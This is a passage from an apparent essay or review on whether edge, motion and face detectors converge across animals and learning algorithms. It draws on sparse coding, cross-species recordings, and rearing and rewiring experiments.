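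Olshausen and Field's control experiment is the most useful result for the question of convergence. Their program learned dots when they gave it artificial pictures built from isolated dots, and gratings when the pictures were built from striped gratings. So the program has no built-in tendency to produce edge filters, and it must have got them from the photographs.

A *Gabor function* describes these filters well. *Representation Learning* (2019) defines it as a plane wave multiplied by an elongated bell curve:

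g(x, y) = exp[ −x′² / 2w² − y′² / 2l² ] × cos(2πf x′ + ψ)

x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ,  y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ

The exponential makes the filter fade out with distance from its centre, over a width *w* and a length *l*. The angle θ sets the filter's orientation, and the frequency *f* sets how fine its stripes are. A wider filter holds more stripes, so it responds to a narrower band of frequencies. When the phase ψ is 0°, the filter has a light stripe in the middle with dark stripes on either side, so it responds to a thin bar. At 90°, it is light on one side and dark on the other, so it responds to an edge.

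In 2006, Smith and Lewicki published a sparse code for sound, which builds a waveform from short patterns, each with its own strength and precise timing. When they optimized the patterns for natural sounds, the patterns resembled filters that other researchers had measured in the auditory nerves of cats, and bandwidth depended on frequency in a similar way. Patterns optimized for human speech also resembled the cat filters. Cat hearing did not evolve for human speech, and Smith and Lewicki suggested that speech may instead have adapted to the mammalian ear. Their result extends the theory to a second sense, but it is poor evidence for learning, because the mechanics of the inner ear largely fix the filters of the auditory nerve.

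### How good is the match?

Although their averages are similar, the learned filters and real receptive fields differ in shape. In 2002, Dario Ringach measured simple cells in macaque V1 and compared them with the filters from sparse coding and from independent component analysis, a related method that finds patterns whose activities are statistically independent. Both methods produced filters with more stripes than the cells had, and did not produce the broadly tuned, blob-like receptive fields common in monkeys.

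Later models have narrowed this gap. Rehn and Sommer's sparse-coding model reproduced the full variety of shapes, but each of its connections needed information about the receptive fields of distant neurons, and it is unclear how the cortex could supply that. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* reports that a network can account for the same variety when each connection changes using only signals available at that connection.

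These repairs also show that the outcome depends on the settings. According to *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* (2019), programs learn mostly Gabor filters when they have no more units than the images have dimensions, and the number of units affects how complex and diverse the patterns become. *Optimization Methods for Convolutional Sparse Coding* adds that many of the original filters were shifted copies of one another because the program treated each patch in isolation. Letting the patterns slide across the image gives a more varied set. Olshausen and Field got similar results from three versions of the penalty on activity, but *Sparse models for Computer Vision* (2017) reports that the choice of penalty has a major effect on whether edge-like filters appear and needs careful tuning. Natural images therefore imply Gabor filters only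 for learners of a certain size with a certain kind of penalty on activity.

Even a perfect match would not show that brains are optimized to limit their activity. *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics* (2013) lists several efficient coding models that have different objectives but all develop realistic simple-cell receptive fields. It is also not settled whether activity in the cortex is sparse. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* cites reports of sparse activity, dense activity and mixtures of the two.

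Several objectives can lead to the same filter, which is a serious problem for a neuroscientist who wants to know why V1 is the way it is. It is partly good news for convergence, because two animals could share the filter without sharing an objective. But the objectives are less varied than they look. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* places methods that maximize sparseness and methods that maximize information in a single family, and Olshausen and Field expected a code with independent units to be sparse as well. None of these programs had to perform a specific task, such as catching prey or spotting a predator. Their results support the claim that learning to describe natural scenes efficiently tends to produce oriented, local filters. They don't show what a learner with one narrow task would find, or whether efficient coding shapes an animal's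 filters over its lifetime or over its evolution.

### Oriented cells from cats to owls

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found these cells decades before anyone derived them from theory. In 1959, they reported that neurons in cat V1 each responded to bars of a particular location, orientation and size. In 1968, they described receptive fields in monkeys. *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding* summarizes the two main types of cell. A simple cell adds up the light and dark in its receptive field, so one filter describes it. A complex cell combines two or more filters in a nonlinear way. Every layer of V1 also has neurons that respond about equally to all orientations.

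Sparse coding explained edge detectors in cats and monkeys that were already known. They therefore do not meet Olah and colleagues' standard for strong evidence of universality, which was a feature that nobody had expected. Animals whose data did not influence the theory offer a fairer test.

*Punctuated evolution of visual cortical circuits* (Schmidt and Wolf, 2021) cites oriented, localized, band-pass receptive fields in placental mammals, marsupials, birds, reptiles and fish. The best like-for-like comparison comes from *Orientation pinwheels in primary visual cortex of a highly visual marsupial* (Jung, Almasi and colleagues, 2022). Jung and colleagues recorded 195 neurons in V1 of the tammar wallaby, a small kangaroo whose ancestors split from those of cats about 160 million years ago. They found that 24% of the neurons had a single filter without an orientation, 43% had a single oriented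 filter, and 33% had several oriented filters. The same analysis of 325 cat neurons had given 29%, 47% and 24%. Earlier studies of opossums and possums had found that fewer than half of their neurons were selective for orientation. Jung and colleagues suggest that the recording technique may explain this low proportion, although the species could also differ.

However, wallaby neurons combine their filters differently. Among neurons with more than one filter, 55% had more than two in wallabies, compared with around 20% in cats. Jung and colleagues speculate that wallabies do processing in V1 that cats spread over several areas.

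Mice and other rodents also have orientation-selective neurons. Those of the agouti, a large rodent that is active by day, are only slightly less selective than the cat's. According to Schmidt and Wolf, however, doubling the spatial frequency of a striped pattern shifts a rodent neuron's preferred orientation by around 30 degrees, which does not happen in cats. A Gabor filter has the same preferred orientation at every frequency, so it cannot describe such a neuron. Recordings guided by artificial networks have also revealed many mouse neurons that differ from Gabor filters in other ways.

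Species also differ in which orientations their neurons most often prefer. Rodents and rabbits have a surplus of neurons for horizontal contours, while pigeons have a surplus for vertical ones. Schmidt and Wolf connect the horizontal surplus to the *visual streak*, a horizontal band of densely packed cells in the retinas of many animals with eyes on the sides of their heads. We would expect this kind of difference under Bosch and colleagues' Umwelt hypothesis. All these animals have neurons tuned to orientation, but their eyes affect which orientations are most common.

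Pettigrew and Konishi reported in 1976 that barn owls have neurons selective for orientation and for binocular disparity, the slight difference between the two eyes' images that indicates distance. These neurons are in the *Wulst*, a ridge along the top of the forebrain. Cats and monkeys also have neurons of both kinds. Birds lack the six-layered cortex that mammals have, so this selectivity does not depend on that large-scale architecture.

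In fish, selectivity for orientation and direction appears as early as the retina. *A crystal-clear zebrafish for in vivo imaging* reports measurements of it in larvae four days after fertilization.

### Motion in flies and mammals, and the octopus

Insects are a much more distant comparison, and the best-studied feature there is the direction of motion. A single light sensor cannot detect direction, since a passing spot brightens it in the same way whichever way the spot is going. At least two sensors are necessary, and something must treat their signals differently. Two models from the middle of the last century show how. The Hassenstein-Reichardt detector compares the signals *A* and *B* from neighbouring points after delaying one of them by a short time τ:

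R(t) = A(t − τ) B(t) − A(t) B(t − τ)

If a spot passes *A* and reaches *B* a time τ later, the delayed signal from *A* coincides with the undelayed signal from *B*, and the first product is large. If the spot moves the other way, the second product is large and *R* is negative. In the Barlow-Levick model, a delayed inhibitory signal from one side instead cancels the response to anything moving from that side.

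Fruit flies have a circuit of this general kind. According to *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion*, signals from the light sensors split into two parallel circuits, an ON channel for the motion of things that get brighter and an OFF channel for the motion of things that get darker. T4 cells compute direction in the ON channel, and T5 cells compute it in the OFF channel. Takemura, Nern and colleagues (2017), in *The comprehensive connectome of a neural substrate for 'ON' motion detection*, traced the wiring of T4 cells with an electron microscope and found that likely excitatory inputs cluster in one part of the cell's branches and inhibitory inputs in another. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* describes the same arrangement in both cell types, with inputs from different kinds of neuron arriving at different positions along lopsided branches.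 This gives the cells the spatial asymmetry that both models require. The real circuit is more elaborate than either model, and *Nonlinear circuits for naturalistic visual motion estimation* notes that the fly's direction-selective neurons take input from more than two points.

Borst and Helmstaedter compared this circuit with the mammalian retina in 2015 and found three similarities. Both systems extract motion in parallel ON and OFF pathways. Within each pathway, both correlate signals with different time courses. In both, the two pathways converge on four groups of neurons, one for each cardinal direction. Borst and Helmstaedter concluded that this scheme is a robust way for neurons to compute the direction of motion.

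The physical problem explains part of the similarity, because detecting direction requires two points and a difference in timing. Separate channels for light and dark are less obviously necessary. They may simply suit neurons, which cannot fire at a negative rate and so have trouble signalling increases and decreases equally well in one channel. *Nonlinear circuits for naturalistic visual motion estimation* argues that a circuit for natural motion should treat light and dark signals differently because this improves its estimates, which is closer to an efficient-coding explanation. If that is right, the split partly reflects the properties of natural scenes.

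Flies also have neurons with elongated receptive fields. *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation* measured one type, ER4d, whose fields average 76 degrees high and 31 degrees wide, and another, ER2, whose fields average 59 by 30 degrees. These proportions are similar to those of a simple cell, but the fields are far larger than those of the wallaby's neurons for central vision, which average 2.3 degrees along their longest side. A field that covers much of the sky could help a fly keep its bearings by a tree trunk or the sun, but it is too large to trace the outline of a leaf. A Gabor filter also needs alternating stripes as well as an elongated shape. It would therefore be a stretch to say that flies and mammals share the edge detector.

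The octopus evolved its camera-like eye separately from vertebrates, and the two kinds of eye differ greatly behind the lens. *The Eye of the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)* describes a retina made up mainly of light sensors, which face the light and send their signals straight to large optic lobes in the brain. In vertebrates, the sensors face away from the light, and further layers of retinal cells process their signals before they leave the eye. But anatomists have found columns of neurons in the octopus optic lobe that probably preserve the layout of the image. *Neural Organization of the Optic Lobe Changes Steadily*, a study of cuttlefish, compares such columns with the mammalian visual cortex and suggests convergent evolution, though it describes the visual systems of cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) as more like those of insects than those of vertebrates.

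Anatomy cannot show what neurons respond to, and nobody had measured visual responses in an octopus's brain until 2023, when Pungor and colleagues did so with calcium imaging. They found small receptive fields for light and dark spots, arranged across the optic lobe as a map of the scene. Some layers were more selective for spot size than others. Responses to light and dark also differed in ways the researchers thought might suit underwater scenes. Because the main findings concerned the position, size and brightness of spots, they support convergence on local receptive fields and on ON and OFF signals, but they are not evidence that octopuses have the oriented filters that sparse coding produces.

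### The layout of orientations

Brains can share a feature and still arrange it differently. In cats, ferrets, primates and tree shrews, neighbouring columns of V1 neurons respond best to similar orientations. The best orientation changes gradually across the surface of the cortex, and at certain points all the orientations meet like the segments of a toy windmill. Neuroscientists call these points *pinwheels*. To compare the maps of large and small brains, they use the pinwheel density,

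ρ = (pinwheels per mm²) × Λ²

where Λ is the distance between neighbouring regions that respond to the same orientation. Multiplying by its square removes the effect of scale, so two maps that differ only in magnification have the same density.

In 2010, Kaschube and colleagues reported practically the same pinwheel density, close to π, in ferrets, tree shrews and galagos (small nocturnal primates). *Random Wiring, Ganglion Cell Mosaics, and the Functional Architecture* reports that these species' layouts differ by a few per cent at most, and that cats later proved to have very similar densities. It also argues that carnivores and the group containing primates and tree shrews most likely evolved the design independently, since they separated early in the history of placental mammals.

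This close match may have little to do with how brains represent the world, so it may be weaker evidence for convergence than it looks. Kaschube and colleagues attributed it to self-organization. In their model, a growing network in which long-range connections dominate settles into a layout with this density. If they are right, π comes from how the cortex wires itself, much as hexagons come from packing circles.

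Meng and colleagues questioned whether the density is constant at all, proposing that it increases with body and brain size. Keil, Kaschube and colleagues (2012) replied in *Response to comment on "universality in the evolution of orientation columns"* that their data covered a forty-fold range of body sizes and did not support this. The wallaby is a problem for a strict constant. Jung and colleagues measured only six maps, but all had densities below π, ranging from 1.95 to 2.97 with an average of 2.6. They described the pinwheels as sparser and less even than those of carnivores and primates.

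Rodents and rabbits have no such map. Their orientation-selective neurons are intermixed in a salt-and-pepper layout. *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* notes that this layout is not completely random, because neurons very close together tend to have similar best orientations. Mice can also organize other features on a larger scale. In *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex*, Goltstein, Laubender and colleagues (2025) imaged about 5,800 responsive neurons per mouse in one layer of the visual cortex and found clusters that responded mainly to the eye on the same side of the head. Researchers had missed these clusters for years, so claims that an animal lacks a map deserve some caution. But many searches in several rodents have found no orientation pinwheels.

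Simple differences in size don't explain why some species have pinwheels and others don't. The agouti's V1 covers about 320 square millimetres, nearly seven times the area in the mouse lemur, one of the smallest primates. Yet the mouse lemur has pinwheels and the agouti has none, so no minimum area can separate them. Schmidt and Wolf reject the ratio of V1 area to retinal area for the same reason, since it is 0.64 in the agouti and 0.4 in the mouse lemur. Weigand and Cuntz (2018), in *Optimal wiring imposes fixed cortical hypercolumn sizes*, proposed that each pinwheel has a fixed number of neurons, about 30,000, and that an animal needs at least about 300 pinwheels to have a map. The agouti is hard to reconcile with this proposal because it seems to have at least as many V1 neurons as some animals with maps. It is also hard to reconcile with the theory in SUNY Optometry's *How brains form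 visual maps*, which links the type of map to how densely a brain samples visual space, and links denser sampling to larger cortical areas.

One anatomical measure predicts the layout better. *Origins of Functional Organization in the Visual Cortex* (Ibbotson and Jung, 2020) compares the density of output cells in the centre of the retina with the density at its edge. Animals with a ratio above 7 have pinwheels, and those with a ratio below 4 do not. The mouse lemur's ratio is 22 and the agouti's is 2.9. But ancestry predicts the layouts equally well, because every rodent and rabbit examined so far has the scattered layout, and that group also tends to have low ratios. No one has yet found an animal that would separate the two explanations, such as a rodent with pinwheels and a high ratio.

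Researchers also disagree about which layout came first. Schmidt and Wolf suggested that the scattered layout may be older and that several lineages evolved pinwheels separately. Jung and colleagues think their wallaby findings make the opposite history more likely, in which pinwheels were already present, or at least possible, in the common ancestor of marsupials and placental mammals, and rodents and rabbits later lost them. On that account, the close agreement between ferrets and galagos is mostly inherited.

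### How many independent trials?

Species that inherited a feature from a common ancestor count as only one independent case, so the table gives two rough counts for each similarity. For the cautious count, we assume inheritance wherever it is plausible, and for the generous count, we assume separate origins wherever they are plausible.

| Likeness | Animals | Cautious count | Generous count |
|---|---|---|---|
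| Oriented edge filters | Mammals, birds, reptiles, fish | 1 | 2 or more |
| Direction of motion from parallel ON and OFF channels | Mammals, flies | 2 | 2 |
| Small receptive fields in a map of the scene | Vertebrates, insects, octopus | 2 | 3 |
| Pinwheels | Primates and tree shrews, carnivores, wallaby, probably barn owl | 2 | 4 |

Cats, monkeys, mice and wallabies provide only one independent test of whether brains converge on oriented filters, because they all inherited a visual cortex from the same ancestor. Owls may provide a second, because they are only distantly related to these mammals and their Wulst is built differently from V1. But fish also have oriented receptive fields, so all these animals may have inherited them from an early vertebrate, and recordings from living animals cannot settle whether they did.

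The fly is a stronger case for convergence in motion detection, because there is little reason to think that the common ancestor of flies and mammals had such complex circuits. That ancestor did have neurons and light-sensitive proteins, so the two lineages started from some of the same parts. The cautious count in the table's third row treats insects and cephalopods as one because of similarities between their visual systems. The pinwheel counts are the highest in the table but the least relevant to abstractions, since mice have the oriented filters without the pinwheel map.

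The sparse-coding program also learned oriented filters, without inheriting anything from an animal. It is therefore stronger evidence that the structure of natural scenes can produce these filters than another dozen mammals would be. It is not completely independent, though, because the people who chose its objective already knew which cells they hoped to explain.

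## Experiments that change what an animal sees or how its brain is wired

A sparse-coding program learns its edge filters from photographs, but an animal's genes could build the same filters without experience. To test whether animals learn theirs, experimenters have changed the input to developing brains.

### Kittens that saw one orientation

Two experiments around 1970 suggested that a cat's edge detectors depend on what it has seen. In one, Hirsch and Spinelli reared kittens with one eye viewing vertical stripes and the other viewing horizontal ones. They found 21 neurons with elongated receptive fields, according to *Development of the Brain depends on the Visual Environment* (Blakemore and Cooper, 1970). Each neuron responded to only one eye, and in 20 of them the receptive field's orientation closely matched the stripes that eye had seen.

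Blakemore and Cooper kept two kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day, which the kittens spent in a cylinder painted with stripes of a single orientation. Blakemore and Mitchell (1973), in *Environmental Modification of the Visual Cortex and the Neural Basis of Learning*, report that this exposure totaled almost 300 hours over five months. Afterwards, no neuron responded to the orientation perpendicular to the stripes. Almost all neurons preferred an orientation within 45 degrees of the stripes, compared with the half expected if preferences were evenly spread. There were no silent patches of cortex and no signs of degeneration, so Blakemore and Mitchell argued that the neurons had changed their receptive fields.

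*Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* summarizes the different results that other groups got. Some recordings showed no cells that preferred the unseen orientations, some showed moderately more cells that preferred the seen one, and some showed no effect on the distribution of preferences. Sampling could explain part of the disagreement, because an electrode that runs down a single orientation column will repeatedly record the same preference.

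Stryker and colleagues guarded against this in *Physiological consequences for the cat's visual cortex*. Their nine cats wore opaque goggles that showed them only horizontal or vertical lines. The researchers recorded at regular intervals along slanted electrode paths, used a computer to help measure each neuron's best orientation, and did not know during the recording which lines the cat had seen. In cats that had seen horizontal lines with one eye and vertical lines with the other, most neurons had no preferred orientation. Those that preferred near-vertical lines tended to respond only to the eye that had seen vertical lines, and the same was true for horizontal. Cats that had seen the same lines with both eyes also had a reduced share of selective neurons, which tended to prefer the orientation the cat had seen.

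These results suggest two accounts of what experience does. On the *instruction* hypothesis, which Blakemore and Cooper supported, a neuron that initially prefers horizontal edges shifts its preference towards the vertical edges the kitten sees. On the *selection* hypothesis, that neuron loses its selectivity or stops responding, while neurons that already preferred vertical edges keep their preference. Stryker and colleagues thought their results were consistent with experience maintaining innate preferences, though they could not rule out that some cells had changed theirs. If selection is the only process, neurons preferring every orientation are present from the start, and what the animal sees can only eliminate some of those preferences.

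Optical imaging let researchers look at a whole cortical area at once. A camera films the exposed cortex, which reflects slightly less light where neurons are active, and a computer turns the films into a map of preferred orientations. In 1999, Sengpiel, Stawinski and Bonhoeffer used it on kittens raised in a striped environment and found that the orientation they had seen took up roughly 60% more cortex. The unseen orientations still took up a large share of the map, which was unexpected given Blakemore and Cooper's results from two kittens.

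A kitten in a striped cylinder can tilt its head, and earlier mask-type goggles could come off (RIKEN BSI News, 2005), so a group at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, fixed goggles to the skull. Their cylindrical lenses stretched everything the kitten saw in one direction. The largest account of this work, *A Postnatal Critical Period for Orientation Plasticity in the Cat Visual Cortex* (Tanaka, Tani and colleagues, 2009), covers 58 kittens, 35 of them with goggles. Wearing vertical goggles for two weeks from about four weeks of age made vertical almost the only orientation on the map. The effect was much smaller when the goggles went on at about seven weeks. In one cat from a later study, *Supranormal orientation selectivity of visual neurons in orientation-restricted animals*, 69% of V1 preferred orientations within 22.5 degrees of vertical, which is a quarter of all orientations. *Development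 and Reorganization of Orientation Representation in the Cat Visual Cortex* reports that a control kitten, whose goggles had lenses with no power, developed a regular map, so wearing goggles was not enough to cause the change.

The effect depends heavily on age. Tanaka and colleagues place the *critical period*, when experience can easily change the map, between about two and eight weeks after birth. After that, the same goggles slightly reduced the territory of the orientation the cat saw. Three days of normal vision erased the extra territory in cats that had worn goggles for only two weeks, starting between days 29 and 39. In cats that had worn them for four weeks or more, a moderate amount remained.

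Tanaka and colleagues think that selection alone cannot explain their maps. They imaged one kitten before and after a week of vertical goggles. Responses to horizontal stripes had fallen, as selection predicts, but responses to vertical stripes had risen, including in places that used to prefer other orientations. This is only suggestive, because a patch on the map pools many neurons, and a minority that always preferred vertical edges may simply have become more active. Ohzawa's group recorded from single cells in cats with the same goggles, and their results are harder to explain by selection alone. Neurons tuned to horizontal outnumbered those tuned to oblique angles, although selection should have caused horizontal cells to be lost first. Instruction would explain this pattern if oblique cells were close enough to vertical to shift their preference to it and horizontal cells were too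 far away.

What a kitten sees alters the mix of orientations in its cortex and probably retunes some cells. But the goggled kittens still had oriented edge detectors, because a vertical world still contains edges. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* found that sparse coding models predict the same thing when given abnormal visual input. The changes also seem to affect what cats can see. Darwin Muir and Donald Mitchell found that stripe-reared cats had poorer acuity for orientations they had not seen as kittens. Mitchell recalls in *My 50 Year Odyssey to Develop Behavioral Methods* that training could not begin before four months of age and that the measurements took three months or more, which left time for some recovery.

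### Animals raised in the dark

Depriving an animal of all vision is a better test of whether edge detectors need visual experience. Sherk and Stryker (1976) recorded from kittens that had never seen anything. Their neurons responded more weakly and erratically than those of adult cats, but neurons in the same column preferred the same orientation, and the preferred orientation changed from one column to the next, much as in adults. They concluded that orientation selectivity is innate. Crair, Gillespie and Stryker (1998), in *The Role of Visual Experience in the Development of Columns*, found orientation maps in kittens by two weeks of age, about a week after their eyes open. Until nearly three weeks, the maps developed identically whether or not the eyes were open.

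In cats deprived of patterned vision, orientation selectivity disappears between about the fourth and seventh weeks. The early cortex can therefore form these filters without patterned vision but apparently cannot maintain them. Experiments on ferrets, which are born at an earlier stage of development, suggest that the cortex needs activity of some kind. The share of ferret V1 neurons selective for orientation rises from about 25% in the fifth week to about 75% by the seventh. Silencing the cortex with a toxin blocked this increase completely, while sewing the eyelids shut only impaired it.

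In another experiment, researchers raised young ferrets on a film of small, flickering dark and bright spots, which kept them from seeing any contours. The ferrets still developed strong orientation selectivity and ordinary simple-cell receptive fields. This also counts against the idea that mammals learn edge detectors from the edges around them. Unlike the ferrets, Olshausen and Field's program learned dots when its pictures contained only dots.

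By contrast, ferrets need visual experience to develop selectivity for the direction of motion. In *The development of direction selectivity in ferret visual cortex* (2006), Li and colleagues could not detect direction selectivity when the eyes opened. It appeared several days later in normal ferrets but never in those raised in the dark. Later visual experience did not produce it in the dark-raised ferrets, although the strength of their neurons' responses recovered. Osikpa and Nielsen, in *Investigating the role of visual experience in the development of different functions*, note that a higher motion area in cats and ferrets also needs visual experience to become selective for direction.

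In the mouse retina, by contrast, the map of preferred directions is mostly in place when the eyes open and matures normally in the dark, according to *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity*. Direction selectivity therefore develops without vision in the retina of one mammal but requires vision in the cortex of another, so there is no single answer to whether mammals learn it.

### Training before the eyes open

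A filter that is present before an animal first sees may still have been learned from earlier activity in the retina. Weeks before a young mammal's eyes work, neurons in its retina burst spontaneously and activate their neighbours, producing waves of activity that travel across the retina and then die out. *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* describes three stages of these *retinal waves* in mice. The first begins before birth. The second lasts for roughly the first ten days after birth, with about one wave a minute, and the third follows from around day 10. *An Evolutionarily Conserved Mechanism for Activity-Dependent Visual Circuit Development* reports that in living mice the waves drive matching waves in the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that receives signals from the eye.

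Albert, Schnabel and Field (2008), in *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns*, asked whether such waves could train edge filters. Their model is a grid of cells with three settings: the proportion of cells that can pass activity on, the size of each cell's neighbourhood, and the number of active neighbours needed to activate a cell. Activity starts somewhere in the grid and spreads until no more cells have enough active neighbours, leaving a ragged blob of active cells surrounded by inactive ones.

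Albert and colleagues then ran independent component analysis, the relative of sparse coding described earlier, on thousands of small patches of these patterns. It produced localized, oriented, band-pass filters like those it learns from photographs. It did so because a wave has either reached a cell or it hasn't, so every blob has a sharp border, and a small stretch of border looks like an edge. Noise with the same correlations between pairs of pixels but no borders did not produce such filters, whereas images from a more realistic model of retinal waves did.

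Under this proposal, the young brain could use a single rule to learn from waves at first and from scenes once the eyes open. What it learned from the waves would already suit the scenes. Albert and colleagues call this "innate learning". *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells* used a different rule, which looks for outputs that change as slowly as possible, and found that model waves could also produce complex cells.

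These results show that waves are a sufficient training set for a computer, but not that they train a brain. Albert and colleagues describe their patterns as an abstraction of spontaneous activity rather than a model of the retina. They tuned the settings so that blobs of every size appear, and acknowledge that real retinal waves are not tuned this way. The cortex also may not receive the waves in the required form. In ferrets, retinal waves barely overlap in time with the first activity in V1, although the relay between them, the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), is still active by itself. Behpour, Field and Albert (2021), in *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern*, therefore extended the idea to activity that arises in the LGN and V1. According to *Glutamatergic Retinal Waves* (2016), nobody had clearly demonstrated that the last stage of waves passes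 through the visual system, and a proper test would have to change the pattern of the waves without changing the amount of activity.

Ge and colleagues came close to such a test in 2021. They found that for a short time before a mouse's eyes open, its retinal waves tend to travel in the direction the scene will move across the retina when the mouse runs forward. When the researchers disrupted this bias over several days, neurons in the superior colliculus developed abnormal responses to direction. *Retinal waves align the concentric orientation map in mouse superior colliculus* (Teh, Sibille and colleagues, 2023) presents a model in which the same bias also lines up a map of orientations with the flow of the scene.

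Results in the retina itself are harder to explain. In *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity*, mice without normal retinal waves in the first week after birth almost completely lost their retina's selectivity for horizontal motion. Yet their later waves had the usual directional bias, so something else must have caused the loss, and the researchers could not find what it was.

If retinal waves do train the first filters, then those filters don't fit neatly into either "innate" or "learned". The animal would learn them, but from activity generated by its own retina, which evolution would have shaped over many generations of seeing animals. Natural scenes would still matter, but indirectly. An edge filter would also be weak evidence of experience with any particular scenery, because blobs, waves and photographs of forests all contain borders, and a learner that codes any of them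 efficiently will find edges.

### Visual signals in auditory cortex

The cortex might have features such as orientation selectivity because each area has its own genetic plan. To test this, Mriganka Sur's group rerouted signals from the eye to a part of the ferret brain that normally processes sound.

The surgery took place on the first day after birth. Normally, fibres from the retina run to the LGN, which supplies V1, and to the superior colliculus. Signals from the ear take a separate route through the medial geniculate nucleus (MGN), which supplies the primary auditory cortex, or A1. The experimenters removed the usual targets of some retinal fibres and the usual input to the MGN, and those fibres grew into the MGN instead. The experimenters left the connections from the MGN to the cortex intact. A1 therefore developed in its normal place and with normal wiring from the thalamus, but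 received signals from the eye.

The map of sound frequency in normal A1 is one-dimensional because the inner ear sorts sounds along a line from low to high. *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, by Roe, Pallas and colleagues, reports a two-dimensional map of the retina in the A1 of the rewired ferrets. Single neurons were selective for orientation and direction, and they included both simple and complex types. They had larger receptive fields and weaker responses to visual stimuli than normal V1 neurons.

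*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) used optical imaging to examine how these neurons were arranged. Neurons with similar preferred orientations sat together in patches, as they do in V1, and individual neurons were about as sharply tuned, but the map was less orderly. In normal ferrets, long-range connections within A1 run mainly in one direction, probably along bands of cells that respond to the same sound frequency. In the rewired ferrets, these connections were more symmetrical and formed clusters, more like those in V1.

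A companion experiment by von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested how the animals used these signals. They rewired only one hemisphere and trained the ferrets to give one response to a sound and another to a light, which they showed only in the half of the visual field that the normal hemisphere processes. When they then showed a light in the other half, which the rewired hemisphere processes, the ferrets responded as they did to light rather than to sound. Destroying the normal visual relay on the rewired side made little difference, but when the researchers also destroyed the rewired A1, the ferrets largely stopped detecting light in that half of the visual field while still detecting sounds. Using the rewired pathway, the ferrets could also distinguish gratings of different fineness, although less well than with the normal pathway.

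Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept these findings but argue that they don't show a new kind of computation. Neither detecting a light nor telling coarse gratings from fine ones requires orientation selectivity, so nobody has shown that the ferrets used the orientation map. Makin and Krakauer also point out that the original researchers themselves offered a modest explanation, that primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they receive. On that explanation, A1 already had the circuits it needed to process visual input.

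Even the modest explanation matters for convergence, because it implies that the genes that distinguish A1 from V1 do not have to specify edge detectors. A piece of cortex can develop them from the eye's signals. However, A1 and V1 are in the same brain and have the same six layers, the same kinds of cells and much the same rules for changing connections. The result is therefore weak evidence about how an octopus or a fly would process the same signals.

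The experiment on rewired ferrets also leaves open whether the cortex learned its map from visual scenes or from activity before the animals could see. *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* cites the ferrets as showing that the statistics of spontaneous activity could determine the early layout of the cortex. But the researchers recorded from adult animals whose rewired cortex had received both spontaneous retinal waves and months of ordinary vision, so either could have produced the map.

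### Faces, with and without sight

Later stages of the visual pathway depend more on learning. Austin Riesen raised monkeys in darkness for their first three to six months. The monkeys then took weeks or even months to learn to tell a circle from a square, which a normal monkey learns in a few days, according to thebrain.lecerveau.ca's *Effects of Visual Deprivation During the Critical Period for Development of Vision*. Raising animals in darkness damages too much to isolate the effect on one feature, so later experimenters removed only a single category from what the animals saw.

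Both monkeys and people have patches of cortex that respond more strongly to faces than to anything else, in roughly the same places in every individual. Arcaro and colleagues (2017) raised three macaques without letting them see a face. Their caregivers wore welding masks, but the monkeys otherwise had a rich visual environment, which included the caregivers' hands. fMRI scans showed that the monkeys had no normal face patches, although they did have patches for other categories, such as hands, and an ordinary map of the visual field. They also showed no preference for looking at faces in pictures, whereas normally raised monkeys have this preference even before their face patches form.

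Arcaro and colleagues propose an explanation for face patches that needs no built-in template for faces. A newborn monkey's visual cortex already has a rough map of the visual field. Monkeys look straight at things that matter to them, so images of faces keep falling on the centre of the retina and exciting the same part of the map. That part becomes selective for faces. Because all monkeys have the same map and similar habits of looking, their face patches end up in the same places.

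In a 2008 study, Sugita also raised infant monkeys without letting them see faces, for between six months and two years, but his monkeys preferred pictures of faces to pictures of objects the first time they saw either. The results of the two studies therefore conflict on whether an interest in faces is innate. Their measurements could both be accurate, since Sugita recorded behaviour and did not scan for face patches.

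Research on people blind from birth seems to contradict the monkey results more directly. In 2020, Murty and colleagues scanned blind volunteers while they explored 3D-printed models of faces, hands, chairs and mazes with their fingers. The lateral fusiform gyrus, the part of the ventral temporal cortex where sighted people have a face region, responded most strongly to the faces. These people had never seen anything in the centre of their gaze, so the region's location cannot be a result of where they habitually looked. Murty and colleagues suggest that its location depends on its long-range connections to other brain regions.

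An earlier study by van den Hurk and colleagues (2017) covered more categories. They played sounds associated with faces, bodies, objects and scenes to 14 people blind from birth. The patterns of activity in ventral temporal cortex distinguished the four categories. A program trained on these patterns could identify which category of picture a sighted person was viewing. The result held for participants born without eyes, whose brains had therefore never received retinal waves either.

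The human studies show that vision is unnecessary for face selectivity, while the monkey study suggests that some kind of experience with faces is necessary. The blind volunteers had touched their own faces and probably other people's, and had spent their lives talking to people. Arcaro's monkeys could have felt their own faces but had far less contact with anyone else's, so the results don't establish that monkeys need to see faces and people do not. Both results would follow if connections determined where the face area forms and experience then made it selective. They could also reflect competition for cortex, because a face-deprived monkey sees many other things that could take over the area, whereas a blind person has no visual categories that could do so.

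fMRI could also miss face cells in a face-deprived monkey if the cells were too scattered to form a patch. When a blind person touches a face, an fMRI response in the fusiform gyrus could be caused by signals from areas that deal with touch or with people. The response would then indicate that the region receives information about faces, but not that it computes the same features as in a sighted person.

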